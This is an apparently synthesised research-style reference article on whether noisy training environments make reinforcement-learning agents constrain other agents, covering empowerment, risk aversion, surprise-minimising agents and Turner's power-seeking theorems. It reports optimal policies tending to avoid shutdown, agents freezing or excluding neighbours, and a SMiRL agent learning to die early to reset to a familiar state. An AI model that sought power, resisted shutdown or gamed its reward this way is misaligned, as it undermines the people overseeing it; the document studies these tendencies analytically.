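# Does environmental unpredictability make trained agents more inclined to constrain other agents?

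## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent acts in a simulated or real environment, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions learns to act in ways that earn more of it. The environment often contains other agents, and its designers decide how predictable it is. Some accounts of agency imply that an agent trained in an unpredictable environment should tend to limit what other agents can do, because other agents are a source of uncertainty that it can remove.

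In a simple example, two agents share a small grid. One gathers food and can also freeze its neighbour for three moves by giving up one unit of food. Its designers train it twice from scratch. In the calm world, food appears on the same squares on a fixed schedule. In the noisy world, the same amount of food appears on average, but on random squares, and a gust of wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The designers then test each trained copy on the same grid with the same neighbour and count how often it freezes the neighbour. The question is whether the copy from the noisy world does so more often, and whether the noise is the reason.

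*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid-world experiment in which an AI assistant could freeze a bystander (an agent that the assistant affects but does not serve) for three timesteps at any moment. The worry that uncertainty could lead an agent to constrain others is older. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) considers an agent that runs car production and loses points whenever its expected output becomes too uncertain. The penalty discourages reckless gambles and encourages the agent to gather information. It also gives the agent an incentive to press the people around it to behave more predictably, much as road engineers do with drivers, and the paper warns that such pressure could become incompatible with human freedom or dignity. The designers wrote that penalty into the agent's goal. It is less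 obvious that a noisy training environment could produce the same pressure without one.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the standard formal model. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function determines the reward the agent receives. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The policy is the rule the agent learns in training for choosing its actions, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. The training environment consists of the states, the transitions, the rewards, and any other agents the designers include.

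Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by their expected return, meaning their average total reward. It therefore treats a food patch that always yields two units as equal to one that yields either nothing or four units on a coin flip. A trained policy's inclination to constrain others is how often it selects actions that limit them, in which states, and how much reward it gives up to do so.

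### Empowerment and risk aversion

To say that one agent has limited another, one needs a measure of what the other could do before and after. The usual candidate is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. In words, it is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its later states or observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from the agent's actions to its sensors:

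E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A the action (or a sequence of actions), S′ what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) a probability distribution over actions. I is mutual information, which equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), with both terms taken in state s. The first term is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense before its action is known, so it grows with the variety of outcomes. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Because empowerment is the maximum over p(a), it measures potential influence, so a neighbour that loses a route loses empowerment even if it never used that route.

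Suppose an agent is in a hall with two doors, and its only actions are "left" and "right". If each action reliably takes it into a different room, it can reach two distinguishable states, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With four doors and an action for each, its empowerment would be 2 bits. If somebody freezes the agent, both actions leave it in the hall, and its empowerment falls to 0.

Noise also lowers the capacity. If a draught sends the agent through the wrong door one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. If the draught does so half the time, the capacity is 0, even though the agent still ends up in one room or the other. If there is no draught but a neighbour freezes the agent at random on half its attempts, the capacity is 0.5 bits. Someone who measured only capacity could barely distinguish the agent frozen half the time from the one sent through the wrong door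 one time in ten.

The formula needs more care when there is a second agent, because what one agent's actions achieve depends on what the other does. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent version does not extend directly to several interacting agents. One solution is to hold the second agent's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this to score how much a person could influence events, given the policy of a robot in the same space.

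Other accounts start from the agent's attitude to uncertainty rather than its range of options. Surprise minimisation means training an agent to keep its experience predictable. Risk aversion means preferring a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to have this preference, gives the example of an agent that chooses a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so the agent gives up $10 for certainty. It does this because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, a certain $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316. An agent with this function and no other wealth would prefer any certain sum above roughly $38 to the gamble.

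### Kinds of unpredictability

"Unpredictable" covers at least three conditions that an experimenter can set separately. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) distinguish uncertainty about what will happen, what others will do, and what the current state is. Their formal model of a game with several learners represents each of these separately. Environmental noise is randomness in the transition function, meaning chance in the world's dynamics or rewards that no agent causes, such as a gust of wind. Social unpredictability comes from the other agents' policies. Observation noise comes from an observation function, which gives the probability of each percept in each true state, and it includes error about the payoffs of the game an agent is in.

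A learner does not encounter these sources of unpredictability separately. When it misses a piece of food, the wind may have moved the food, the neighbour may have got there first, or the learner's sensors may have misreported the square. Freezing the neighbour would remove only the social unpredictability and would not affect the wind. So if more wind in training does lead to more freezing, some mechanism must connect the two, and the accounts of agency differ on whether such a mechanism exists.

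Unpredictability can also be temporary. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish noise that an agent can learn to predict from noise that is truly random. A neighbour with regular habits looks random only until the agent has a good model of it. The agent can therefore remove this unpredictability by learning the neighbour's habits, without freezing the neighbour.

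Scarcity and threat are both distinct from unpredictability. Scarcity is a low average supply of resources, and it can be perfectly predictable, as when one piece of food appears every hundred steps, always on the same square. Threat is the prospect of harm, such as a predator that comes every nightfall. Either could make an agent hostile to its neighbours even in a world without noise. Psychologists who study childhood adversity make the same distinctions. *Childhood environmental adversity is not linked to lower levels of cooperative behaviour* separates harshness, meaning externally caused levels of illness and death, from unpredictability, meaning variation in that harshness over time and place. *Environmental adversity, life-history traits and cognitive functioning in children and adolescents* describes a second model, which divides adversity into threat and deprivation. Unpredictability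 in the first model is variation in danger, so findings about it do not carry over easily to a world that is noisy but safe. There is also little agreement on how to measure unpredictability. *Hidden dynamics of economic hardship* cites a review of 21 studies published since 2020 that between them used 15 different measures.

### Kinds of conduct

Constraining another agent means acting so that the other agent can reach fewer outcomes by its own choices than it otherwise could. The clearest example is freezing the other agent, but an agent can also block a passage, exclude another from a resource or region, or remove it from the game. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an assistant that stops on the one square a bystander is trying to reach has constrained the bystander even if it didn't mean to.

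The word "otherwise" makes the definition difficult to apply because it requires a baseline. Yang and colleagues measure disempowerment as how much lower a bystander's total empowerment over an episode is with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. In one of their layouts, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the trapping box where it is. This counts as a loss for the bystander because a random assistant would sometimes move the box, but it would not count as a loss if the baseline were a grid with no assistant. Comparing a calm-trained agent with a noise-trained one avoids part of this difficulty, since each can serve as the baseline for the other.

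Several other responses to an uncertain world look unfriendly but don't constrain other agents. The most common in the experimental literature is defection in a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. A defector leaves its partner poorer, but the partner still has the same moves available in the next round. The distinction is less clear when agents harvest a shared resource. An agent that takes the last fish from a pond has defected and has also removed everyone's option to fish.

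An agent can also withdraw. In the simulation by Salge and colleagues, an agent that maximised its own empowerment mostly avoided a neighbour that moved at random, though it readily ran into one that moved in a straight line. Keeping its distance left the neighbour free to go where it liked. An agent that hides its position or plans changes what others know but not which actions are available to them. Noise might encourage any of these responses, so a finding that agents "cooperate less" under noise does not show whether they constrain others more.

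### The standard of evidence

A positive answer needs an experiment that varies the noise in training and holds the average reward fixed. Noise usually lowers an agent's reward, so the experiment has to compensate for the loss. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) added several kinds of randomness to four Atari video games to test learning algorithms. In one version of Breakout, where the player knocks out blocks with a ball, one hit in four left the block standing and earned nothing, and performance fell to 15% of the baseline. An agent trained on that version experiences less reward as well as more noise, and either could explain how it treats other agents. Raising the reward for each successful hit by a third would restore the average per hit, but it wouldn't make up for the points an agent loses by playing worse. The grid with the gusts has the same flaw. The wind can blow the agent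 past the food, so it may eat less even when the supply is equal, and the designers would have to adjust the supply until both copies earned about the same reward.

The agent must also be able to restrict other agents, and must have to give something up to do so. If it can't restrict them, its peaceful behaviour isn't evidence of a peaceful inclination. If it can restrict them without giving anything up, it may do so out of indifference, because nothing in training discourages it. Requiring a sacrifice distinguishes inclination from indifference and lets us measure how strong the inclination is, by how much food the agent will give up to keep its neighbour still.

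Finally, the experimenters must give both copies the same test after training and measure the other agent's options in it. As the half-bit example shows, a neighbour has less empowerment in a windy world than in a calm one even if nobody touches it, so comparing the two training worlds would count the wind's effect as constraint. A common test also shows whether the behaviour lasts. If the noise-trained copy also freezes its neighbour on a calm grid, training has given it an inclination to constrain others. If it does so only while the wind blows, the noise is prompting the behaviour at the time, which is a weaker finding and calls for a different remedy.

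An experiment counts for or against the claim only as far as it meets these conditions, and a striking result can fall well short of them. Barsainyan and colleagues also modified Atari boxing, hiding the right half of the screen at random for 75% of each episode. The trained agents came to confine their opponents to the area they could see, which is constraint under a form of observation noise. But cornering an opponent is also a good tactic when the whole screen is visible, and the paper gives no count of how often agents did it then. Hiding half the screen may therefore have caused the confinement or only determined which side of the ring it happened on.

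## What empowerment, surprise minimisation and risk aversion predict

Noise gives an agent more reason to learn to constrain its neighbour only if it increases the gain from doing so. An account of agency can therefore explain why an agent would constrain its neighbour without predicting that it would do so more in a noisy world. The calculations below are original to this reference and show how noise changes the gain for agents that maximise empowerment, minimise surprise or are averse to risk. Depending on the agent and the layout of the world, noise raises the gain, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

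### Empowerment when the noise is everywhere

In the earlier example of the hall with two doors, a neighbour jostles the agent through the wrong door with probability q, and the wind independently does the same with probability e. If both happen, they cancel out, so the agent ends up in the wrong room with probability e(1 − q) + q(1 − e).

The agent's empowerment is 1 bit minus the binary entropy of that probability. Binary entropy, h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), is the uncertainty in bits about whether an event with probability x will happen. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when the odds are even. Freezing the neighbour reduces q to 0, so the gain from freezing is

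h(e(1 − q) + q(1 − e)) − h(e) bits.

Suppose the neighbour interferes one time in five, so q = 0.2. With no wind, freezing the neighbour raises the agent's empowerment from 0.28 bits to 1, a gain of 0.72. If the wind also interferes one time in five, freezing the neighbour raises empowerment from 0.10 bits to 0.28, a gain of only 0.18. World noise therefore weakens the motive to freeze the neighbour. When the wind is strong enough to make both outcomes equally likely whatever the agent does, freezing the neighbour doesn't increase empowerment at all.

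This happens because the entropy curve is steep near 0 and flat near one half, so the first source of error removes most of the agent's control and a second source removes less. The gain from freezing falls as e rises, for every q between 0 and one half. It also falls in relative terms, since freezing multiplies empowerment by 3.6 in still air and by 2.9 when e = 0.2.

For agents that move continuously, too, freezing a neighbour gains less empowerment when the world is noisier. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, compute the empowerment of such agents as the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. In one dimension this is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the power of the agent's pushes and N is the variance of the noise. If P = 3 and a neighbour adds 1 to the variance, freezing the neighbour gains the agent 1.10 bits when the world's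 own noise has a variance of 0.2, 0.34 bits when the variance is 1, and 0.10 bits when it is 3. A storm that throws the agent into many different states doesn't add to its empowerment because, as Tiomkin and colleagues emphasise, empowerment counts only the variety that the agent can bring about intentionally.

Observation noise has the same effect in the hall, since a sensor that reports the wrong room with probability e is as bad for the agent as wind that sends it to the wrong room with the same probability.

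### Empowerment when there is one quiet refuge

The result changes if the agent can shelter from the wind. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that empowerment is a property of a state and the world's dynamics, and that training an agent to maximise empowerment partly means training it to visit states where empowerment is high. In a windy world, the sheltered states have the highest empowerment.

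Suppose one place is completely out of the wind and has room for one agent. Inside, every action has its intended effect and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. Outside, its empowerment is 1 − h(e) bits. If a rival would otherwise take the place, the agent gains h(e) bits by keeping the rival out, so in this case the gain rises with noise.

| Probability that the wind reverses an action | Gain from freezing a neighbour, with wind everywhere (q = 0.2) | Gain from keeping a rival out of the only refuge |
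|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that constraining the other agent carries a penalty equivalent to 0.3 bits. If there is wind everywhere, freezing the other agent is worthwhile only when the wind reverses fewer than about 13% of actions. If there is a single refuge, excluding the other agent from it is worthwhile only when the wind reverses more than about 5%. As noise rises, an agent with the same goal would therefore stop constraining the other agent in the first world and start doing so in the second.

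The motive to exclude depends on both noise and scarcity. Noise makes shelter valuable, but the rival's presence is a disadvantage only because shelter is scarce. If there were a second refuge, the agent would gain nothing by keeping its rival out of the first, however hard the wind blew. An increase in exclusion in a world with only one refuge would therefore be a joint effect of noise and scarcity. An experimenter could separate the two by adding refuges while leaving the wind unchanged.

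A shortage of quiet places can matter even when the refuge has room for both agents. Suppose the neighbour also enters, and jostles the agent there with probability 0.2. The agent can freeze it, put up with it, or go outside, where it is alone with the wind. Freezing is worth the smaller of h(0.2) and h(e), because the agent would otherwise choose the better alternative. Without wind the gain is 0, because the agent can leave. More wind makes leaving less attractive and so strengthens the motive to freeze the neighbour, until e = 0.2, after which the gain stays at 0.72 bits.

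### Surprise minimisation

For an agent that minimises surprise, the gain from freezing a neighbour is the entropy this removes from the agent's observations. Suppose the agent observes two things at each step: which of four equally likely squares the neighbour has moved to, and which way the wind is blowing. The neighbour contributes 2 bits of entropy. If the wind has two equally likely directions, it contributes 1 bit, and freezing the neighbour reduces the total from 3 bits to 1. If the wind has eight equally likely directions, it contributes 3 bits, and freezing the neighbour reduces the total from 5 bits to 3. The gain is 2 bits in both cases because the entropies of independent sources add, so on this account noise does not change the agent's motive to freeze its neighbour.

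The result requires the agent to observe the two sources separately. In the hall with two doors it can't, because the wind and the neighbour both affect which room the agent ends up in. Once the agent has chosen a door, its uncertainty about the room is h(e(1 − q) + q(1 − e)) bits if the neighbour can move and h(e) bits if the neighbour is frozen. The difference is the gain from freezing the neighbour. It equals the gain under empowerment, and falls from 0.72 bits to 0.18 as e rises from 0 to 0.2.

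The result also requires the neighbour's movements to be independent of the wind. Suppose the neighbour stays where it is in still air but runs to one of the four squares at random whenever a gust comes. If gusts come on a fraction g of the steps, the neighbour adds 2g bits of uncertainty on top of the uncertainty about the gusts. That is nothing in a calm world and 1 bit when half the steps are gusty. Environmental noise then makes the neighbour less predictable, and the motive to freeze it grows as gusts become more frequent. This could easily happen when the neighbour is also a learning agent whose policy responds to the weather. Experimenters can rule it out by giving the neighbour a fixed script that ignores the wind.

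An agent with limited time also has to choose which uncertainty to remove. Suppose it can either freeze its neighbour or put up a windbreak that stops the wind altogether. Freezing the neighbour removes 2 bits of uncertainty, while the windbreak removes 1 bit if there are two wind directions and 3 bits if there are eight. More noise could therefore divert the agent from constraining its neighbour, even though freezing it would remove as much uncertainty as before.

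The agent also doesn't have to act on the source at all. Salge and colleagues observe that motivations based on predictability tend to put agents in stable, easily predictable surroundings. An agent could reach such surroundings by moving away from its neighbour, and experiments with surprise-minimising agents can show whether they move away or act on the source. If the only predictable place has room for just one agent, however, the refuge calculation applies here too. The agent's uncertainty about the result of its action is 0 inside and h(e) outside, so keeping the rival out is worth h(e) bits.

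### Risk aversion

The strength of a risk-averse agent's motive to constrain its neighbour is the largest certain amount it would give up to remove the risk the neighbour creates. Suppose the neighbour's behaviour brings the agent a gain or a loss of 4 units with equal probability. In the noisy world, the weather independently brings another gain or loss of 4 units, also with equal probability. The weather is a background risk, which the agent bears whatever it chooses.

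The simplest model of risk aversion is mean-variance preference, in which the agent values a prospect at its mean minus k/2 times its variance, where k is a constant. Because the variances of independent risks add, removing the neighbour's gamble, which has a variance of 16, is worth 8k however much noise the weather adds.

The result changes if the agent subtracts k times the standard deviation instead. In calm weather, the neighbour's gamble adds 4k to the penalty. In noisy weather, the standard deviation is √32, or about 5.66, with both gambles and 4 without the neighbour's, so the neighbour's gamble adds only 1.66k. Noise therefore weakens the agent's motive to constrain the neighbour.

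Logarithmic utility gives the opposite result. Suppose the agent has a wealth of 10 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. In calm weather, the neighbour's gamble leaves it with 14 or 6 with equal probability, which is as good as having √84, or about 9.17, for certain. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.83 to remove the gamble. In noisy weather, it faces four equally likely outcomes of 18, 10, 10 and 2. If it pays a price p to remove the neighbour's gamble, the weather still leaves it with either 14 − p or 6 − p. The most it would pay is the price at which (14 − p)(6 − p) = 60, which is about 1.28. The background risk raises this price by about half because both gambles could go wrong together and leave the agent with only 2 units, and under logarithmic utility each unit matters more when the agent has fewer.

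Economists have worked out which utility functions behave in this way. Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, call a risk-averse agent risk vulnerable if adding an unfair background risk, meaning one with an average of zero or less, always makes the agent more averse to any other independent risk. They show that an agent is risk vulnerable exactly when no such background risk can make an undesirable risk desirable.

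The mathematical condition concerns absolute risk aversion, r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), which measures how sharply the utility function u curves relative to its slope at wealth w. For an agent whose absolute risk aversion falls as it gets richer, Gollier and Pratt give a sufficient condition for risk vulnerability:

r″ ≥ r′r

A background risk leaves the agent richer in some cases and poorer in others. Its risk aversion towards a further small gamble is a weighted average of r over those cases, with more weight on the poorer ones because an extra unit of wealth is worth more there. If r falls steeply at low wealth and levels off at high wealth, the poorer cases raise this average by more than the richer cases lower it. Logarithmic utility is an example, with r = 1/w, r″ = 2/w³ and r′r = −1/w³.

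Huang and Stapleton (2015), in *Higher Order Risk Vulnerability*, find that the property holds for every utility function with marginal utility (w + a)^(−γ), where γ is positive. This includes logarithmic utility. Kimball (1993), in *Standard Risk Aversion*, gives a stronger condition that is easier to check. Absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, must both fall with wealth. Logarithmic utility also meets this condition, since the two are 1/w and 2/w.

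Many risk-averse agents are not risk vulnerable in the strict sense. The exponential utility function from the previous section, 1 − e^(−0.01w), has the same absolute risk aversion at every wealth level, so an agent with that function would pay about 8 cents to avoid an even gamble of plus or minus $4, with or without the weather risk. For agents that care only about the mean and the standard deviation, *Variance Vulnerability, Background Risks, and Mean-Variance Preferences* derives parallel conditions. It also shows that these preferences are compatible with expected utility under independent background risks only when the risks are jointly normal, and an even gamble is not normally distributed.

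Bacon, Conte and Moffatt note in *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* that there is considerable evidence that people's absolute risk aversion falls as their wealth grows. That tells us little about a trained agent, because its attitude to risk depends on its reward and its learning algorithm. An ordinary reinforcement learner would not give up any expected reward just to reduce variance. But it may still be risk-averse about food if its designers reward it for the logarithm of the food it holds or end the episode when it starves. An experimenter would have to check how reward depends on resources before calling such an agent risk-neutral.

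Scarcity also raises the amount the agent would pay to remove the neighbour's gamble, so its effect is easy to mistake for that of noise. With logarithmic utility and no background risk, the agent would pay 1.07 at a wealth of 8 and 1.28 at a wealth of about 6.9. Noisy weather led it to pay the same 1.28 at a wealth of 10.

The risk premium measures how much the agent wants to escape the gamble. It could escape by freezing the neighbour or by moving out of the neighbour's reach, so the theory doesn't predict whether a risk-averse learner will restrict its neighbours or withdraw from them.

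The refuge is the only arrangement in which noise affects all these agents in the same direction. For the logarithmic agent with a wealth of 10, shelter is worth 0.20 when the weather is a gamble of plus or minus 2, and 0.83 when it is plus or minus 4. Shelter also becomes more valuable as noise increases under the variance and standard-deviation penalties. When only one agent can have the refuge, more noise therefore gives each of these agents more reason to exclude a rival.

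### The power-seeking theorems

The calculations so far give the agent a specific motive. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask what an optimal policy would do under most of the reward functions an agent might have. They measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

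Here R is a reward function drawn at random, γ is the discount factor, and V* is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can obtain under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states it can never leave has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

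The central argument rests on symmetry. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to one permanent destination or right to a choice of two. If left is best under some reward function, swapping the left destination's reward with that of either destination on the right makes right best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right, so at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to shutdown, a single state that the agent can't leave. They prove that policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because most reward functions make some other destination better.

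The theorems allow for random transitions, but they compare two actions within one world, not a calm world with a noisy one, so they don't imply that noise makes agents seek more power. The proofs also need the options that follow one action to contain an exact copy of those that follow the other, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make this hard to satisfy. For example, if the path to a single destination on the left succeeds nine times in ten, and the paths to two destinations on the right succeed seven and eight times in ten, relabelling the states no longer produces a copy. The theorem then doesn't apply, though the tendency to seek power may still exist.

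POWER can also replace empowerment in the hall with two doors. If the agent stays permanently in the room it enters, and the rooms' rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, its POWER is 2/3 − f/3, where f is the probability that it lands in the wrong room. Freezing a neighbour that interferes one time in five raises POWER by 0.067 without wind, and by 0.04 when the wind interferes equally often. Noise that is everywhere therefore weakens the motive to freeze the neighbour on this measure too.

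The link from power-seeking to constraining other agents is unproved. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 has a one-third probability of being optimal, while the alternative, which leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, has a two-thirds probability.

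Optimal policies also differ from trained ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Turner and Tadepalli for a broad class of decision-makers whose objective can be switched among a family of goals. It also reports Turner's caution that trained policies do not optimise reward. To predict how an agent trained in a noisy world would behave, one would need to know what it learned there, as well as which policy would have earned the most reward.

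### Power-seeking from a drive to reduce uncertainty

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect power-seeking to uncertainty more directly. They argue that an agent may seek power even when power doesn't immediately increase its reward, because it is driven to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both offer the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about that reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

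Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its probability given past experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a variant that replaces exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the gap between its current policy and the optimal one. They show that variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that an agent can learn, equals true empowerment minus this gap. As the agent learns, the gap closes and the estimate rises to its maximum, so they conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment.

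The equation supports only a weaker conclusion. In a given situation, closing the gap makes the agent's estimate of its empowerment accurate but does not change its true empowerment. To show that the agent seeks power, one would also have to show that it moves to situations where its true empowerment is higher, or changes the world to raise it. The argument also requires that the agent have unlimited computing power and already consider its actual environment possible. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments and do not compare agents in worlds with different amounts of noise.

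They also describe the drive to reduce uncertainty as curiosity about the environment, which concerns what the agent can still learn. A curious agent can learn the habits of an unfamiliar neighbour only while the neighbour can move, so curiosity on its own gives the agent a reason to leave the neighbour free until it can predict what the neighbour will do.

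## Agents rewarded for keeping the world predictable

An agent that loses reward through uncertainty could act on the source of the uncertainty or move away from it, and the calculations for surprise minimisation don't determine which it will do. Experiments with two training methods, SMiRL and IC2, show which it does, because these methods give an agent no goal except a predictable world. The agent's behaviour depends largely on whether it keeps track of things it can't see.

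### SMiRL: a reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was for being in familiar states. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode the agent has no record of past states. After every step it fits a simple probability model, with parameters θ, to the states it has been in so far during that episode. The reward for the next state is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

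r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ; θₜ₋₁)

The agent then adds the new state to its record and refits the model. Its policy takes the state, θ and the step count as inputs, so it can learn to accept unfamiliar states now to make later ones familiar. In Tetris, θ is the fraction of past steps on which each square of the board held a block, and the reward is the sum of the log-probabilities for all the squares.

On a shared grid, an agent could increase this reward by freezing a neighbour. Suppose the neighbour stood on a certain square in five of the first ten steps. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to finding it there, so the square contributes ln 0.5 = −0.69 to the reward whether the neighbour is there or not. If the agent then freezes the neighbour on that square for ten steps, the neighbour will have been there in 15 of 20 steps, and the contribution rises to −0.29. After thirty steps of freezing, it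 is −0.13. Driving the neighbour off the square for good would increase the reward by the same amounts, so SMiRL rewards getting rid of a neighbour as much as holding it still.

Berseth and colleagues chose mainly "unstable" environments, which become disorderly unless the agent acts. In Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows and stopped losing games. In a version of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, but they can't enter one room. The doors to that room change position every episode. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors and shelter in the room, although the search exposed it to more surprise at first.

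The agent sometimes acted on the source of unpredictability instead. In the Atari game Assault, it hid at the left of the screen but also shot ships effectively, and in Carnival it reduced the number of moving objects. The estimated entropy of the states it visited was 124.9 in Assault (compared with 181.8 for random play) and 107.7 in Carnival (compared with 130.8). In Doom, it learned to die as soon as possible because a new episode returned it to a familiar starting position, so Berseth and colleagues made it invulnerable during training.

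In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained a SMiRL agent in a game called Butterflies. The butterflies move at random and the agent sees the whole map, so it can't make its observations more predictable by looking away. It learned to catch the butterflies, which removes them from the map. In a maze where nothing else moved, the same kind of agent stood still. But the maze contained nothing to catch, so it can't serve as a low-noise control for Butterflies.

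### IC2: a reward for stable beliefs

An agent with a limited view can avoid surprise by looking away from whatever is unpredictable, which is easier than controlling it. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang et al., 2021) illustrates this with an agent in a field where a goat wanders about. If the agent's reward depends only on what it sees next, it can turn away from the goat. If the agent keeps a model of the whole field, turning away leaves it unsure where the goat is. It can reduce that uncertainty by finding the goat, then build a fence around it to stop it from wandering.

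Rhinehart and colleagues built this idea into a method called Intrinsic Control via Information Capture, or IC2. The agent learns a model that summarises the state of the world, including the parts out of view, as a set of hidden variables z. At each step the model produces a belief qₜ(z), which is a probability distribution over the current state given everything the agent has seen and done in the episode. The agent also keeps the average of its beliefs so far, q̄(z). Its reward is

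r = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) = E[log q̄(z)] − E[log qₜ(z)],

where both averages are over qₜ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the current belief differs from the average one. It is 0 when they are the same, so the agent does best when its beliefs stay constant.

The first term on the right, which Rhinehart and colleagues call the niche creation reward, is SMiRL's reward applied to beliefs instead of observations. The second term is the entropy of the current belief, so IC2 partly rewards the agent for being uncertain, which is meant to encourage exploration. Rhinehart and colleagues also tested a certainty reward, which is higher when the current belief has less entropy, and an information-gain reward, which measures how much each new observation sharpens the model's predicted belief.

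A small calculation made for this reference shows what each reward favours. A mover jumps at random to one of four squares at every step, and the agent has an accurate model of how it moves. The table gives each reward, in bits per step, when the agent has for a long time stayed out of sight of the mover, watched it, or kept it stopped on a known square.

| Reward | Hiding | Watching | Stopping |
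|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL, applied to what the agent sees | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Only niche creation rewards an agent more for stopping the mover than for hiding from it or watching it. SMiRL rewards hiding as much as stopping, because an agent that can't see the mover also has a steady view. Information gain rewards watching more than stopping, because the agent has nothing more to learn from the mover once it is stopped.

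The IC2 row gives less support for stopping the mover than the story of the goat implies. Once the agent believes a hidden mover is equally likely to be in any of the four squares, the credit for uncertainty cancels the 2 bits that niche creation subtracts, so IC2 penalises hiding only while the belief is changing. If the agent sees the mover once and then turns away, it loses 0.42 bits on the next step and 0.19 on the one after. The loss may last longer with a learned model such as Rhinehart and colleagues', which represents its beliefs with five samples and whose guesses about an unseen object may keep shifting. We therefore can't tell from this calculation what a trained IC2 agent will do.

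### Hiding, watching and stopping

Rhinehart and colleagues compared the rewards in three environments where the agent sees only part of the scene. They gave the agents no reward for the task. For each method, they trained three agents from different random seeds and tested each one for 50 episodes after 5 million environment steps. A separate exploration policy collected extra data for the model, since an agent has no reason to stop objects that its model doesn't represent.

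**TwoRoom** is a grid with an empty room and a room of moving particles. The agent can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. The larger version has a 15-by-15 grid and five particles, and the agent sees a 5-by-5 area. Rhinehart and colleagues measured the fraction of particles the agent had stopped, the fraction it could see, and the entropy of the particles' positions over a 100-step episode. The IC2 agent sought out the particles and stopped them. The SMiRL agent often hid in the empty room, and the information-gain agent found and watched the particles without stopping them.

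**DefendTheCenter**, a Doom scenario, puts the agent at the centre of a circular arena, where it can turn and shoot at approaching monsters for 500 steps. The measures were the number of monsters killed, the number visible and the game's own score. The IC2 agent usually kept turning in one direction and reliably shot the monsters it met. With niche creation alone, the agent shot the monsters in front of it at the start, then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared, which combined stopping monsters with hiding from them. The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then kept it in the middle of the screen.

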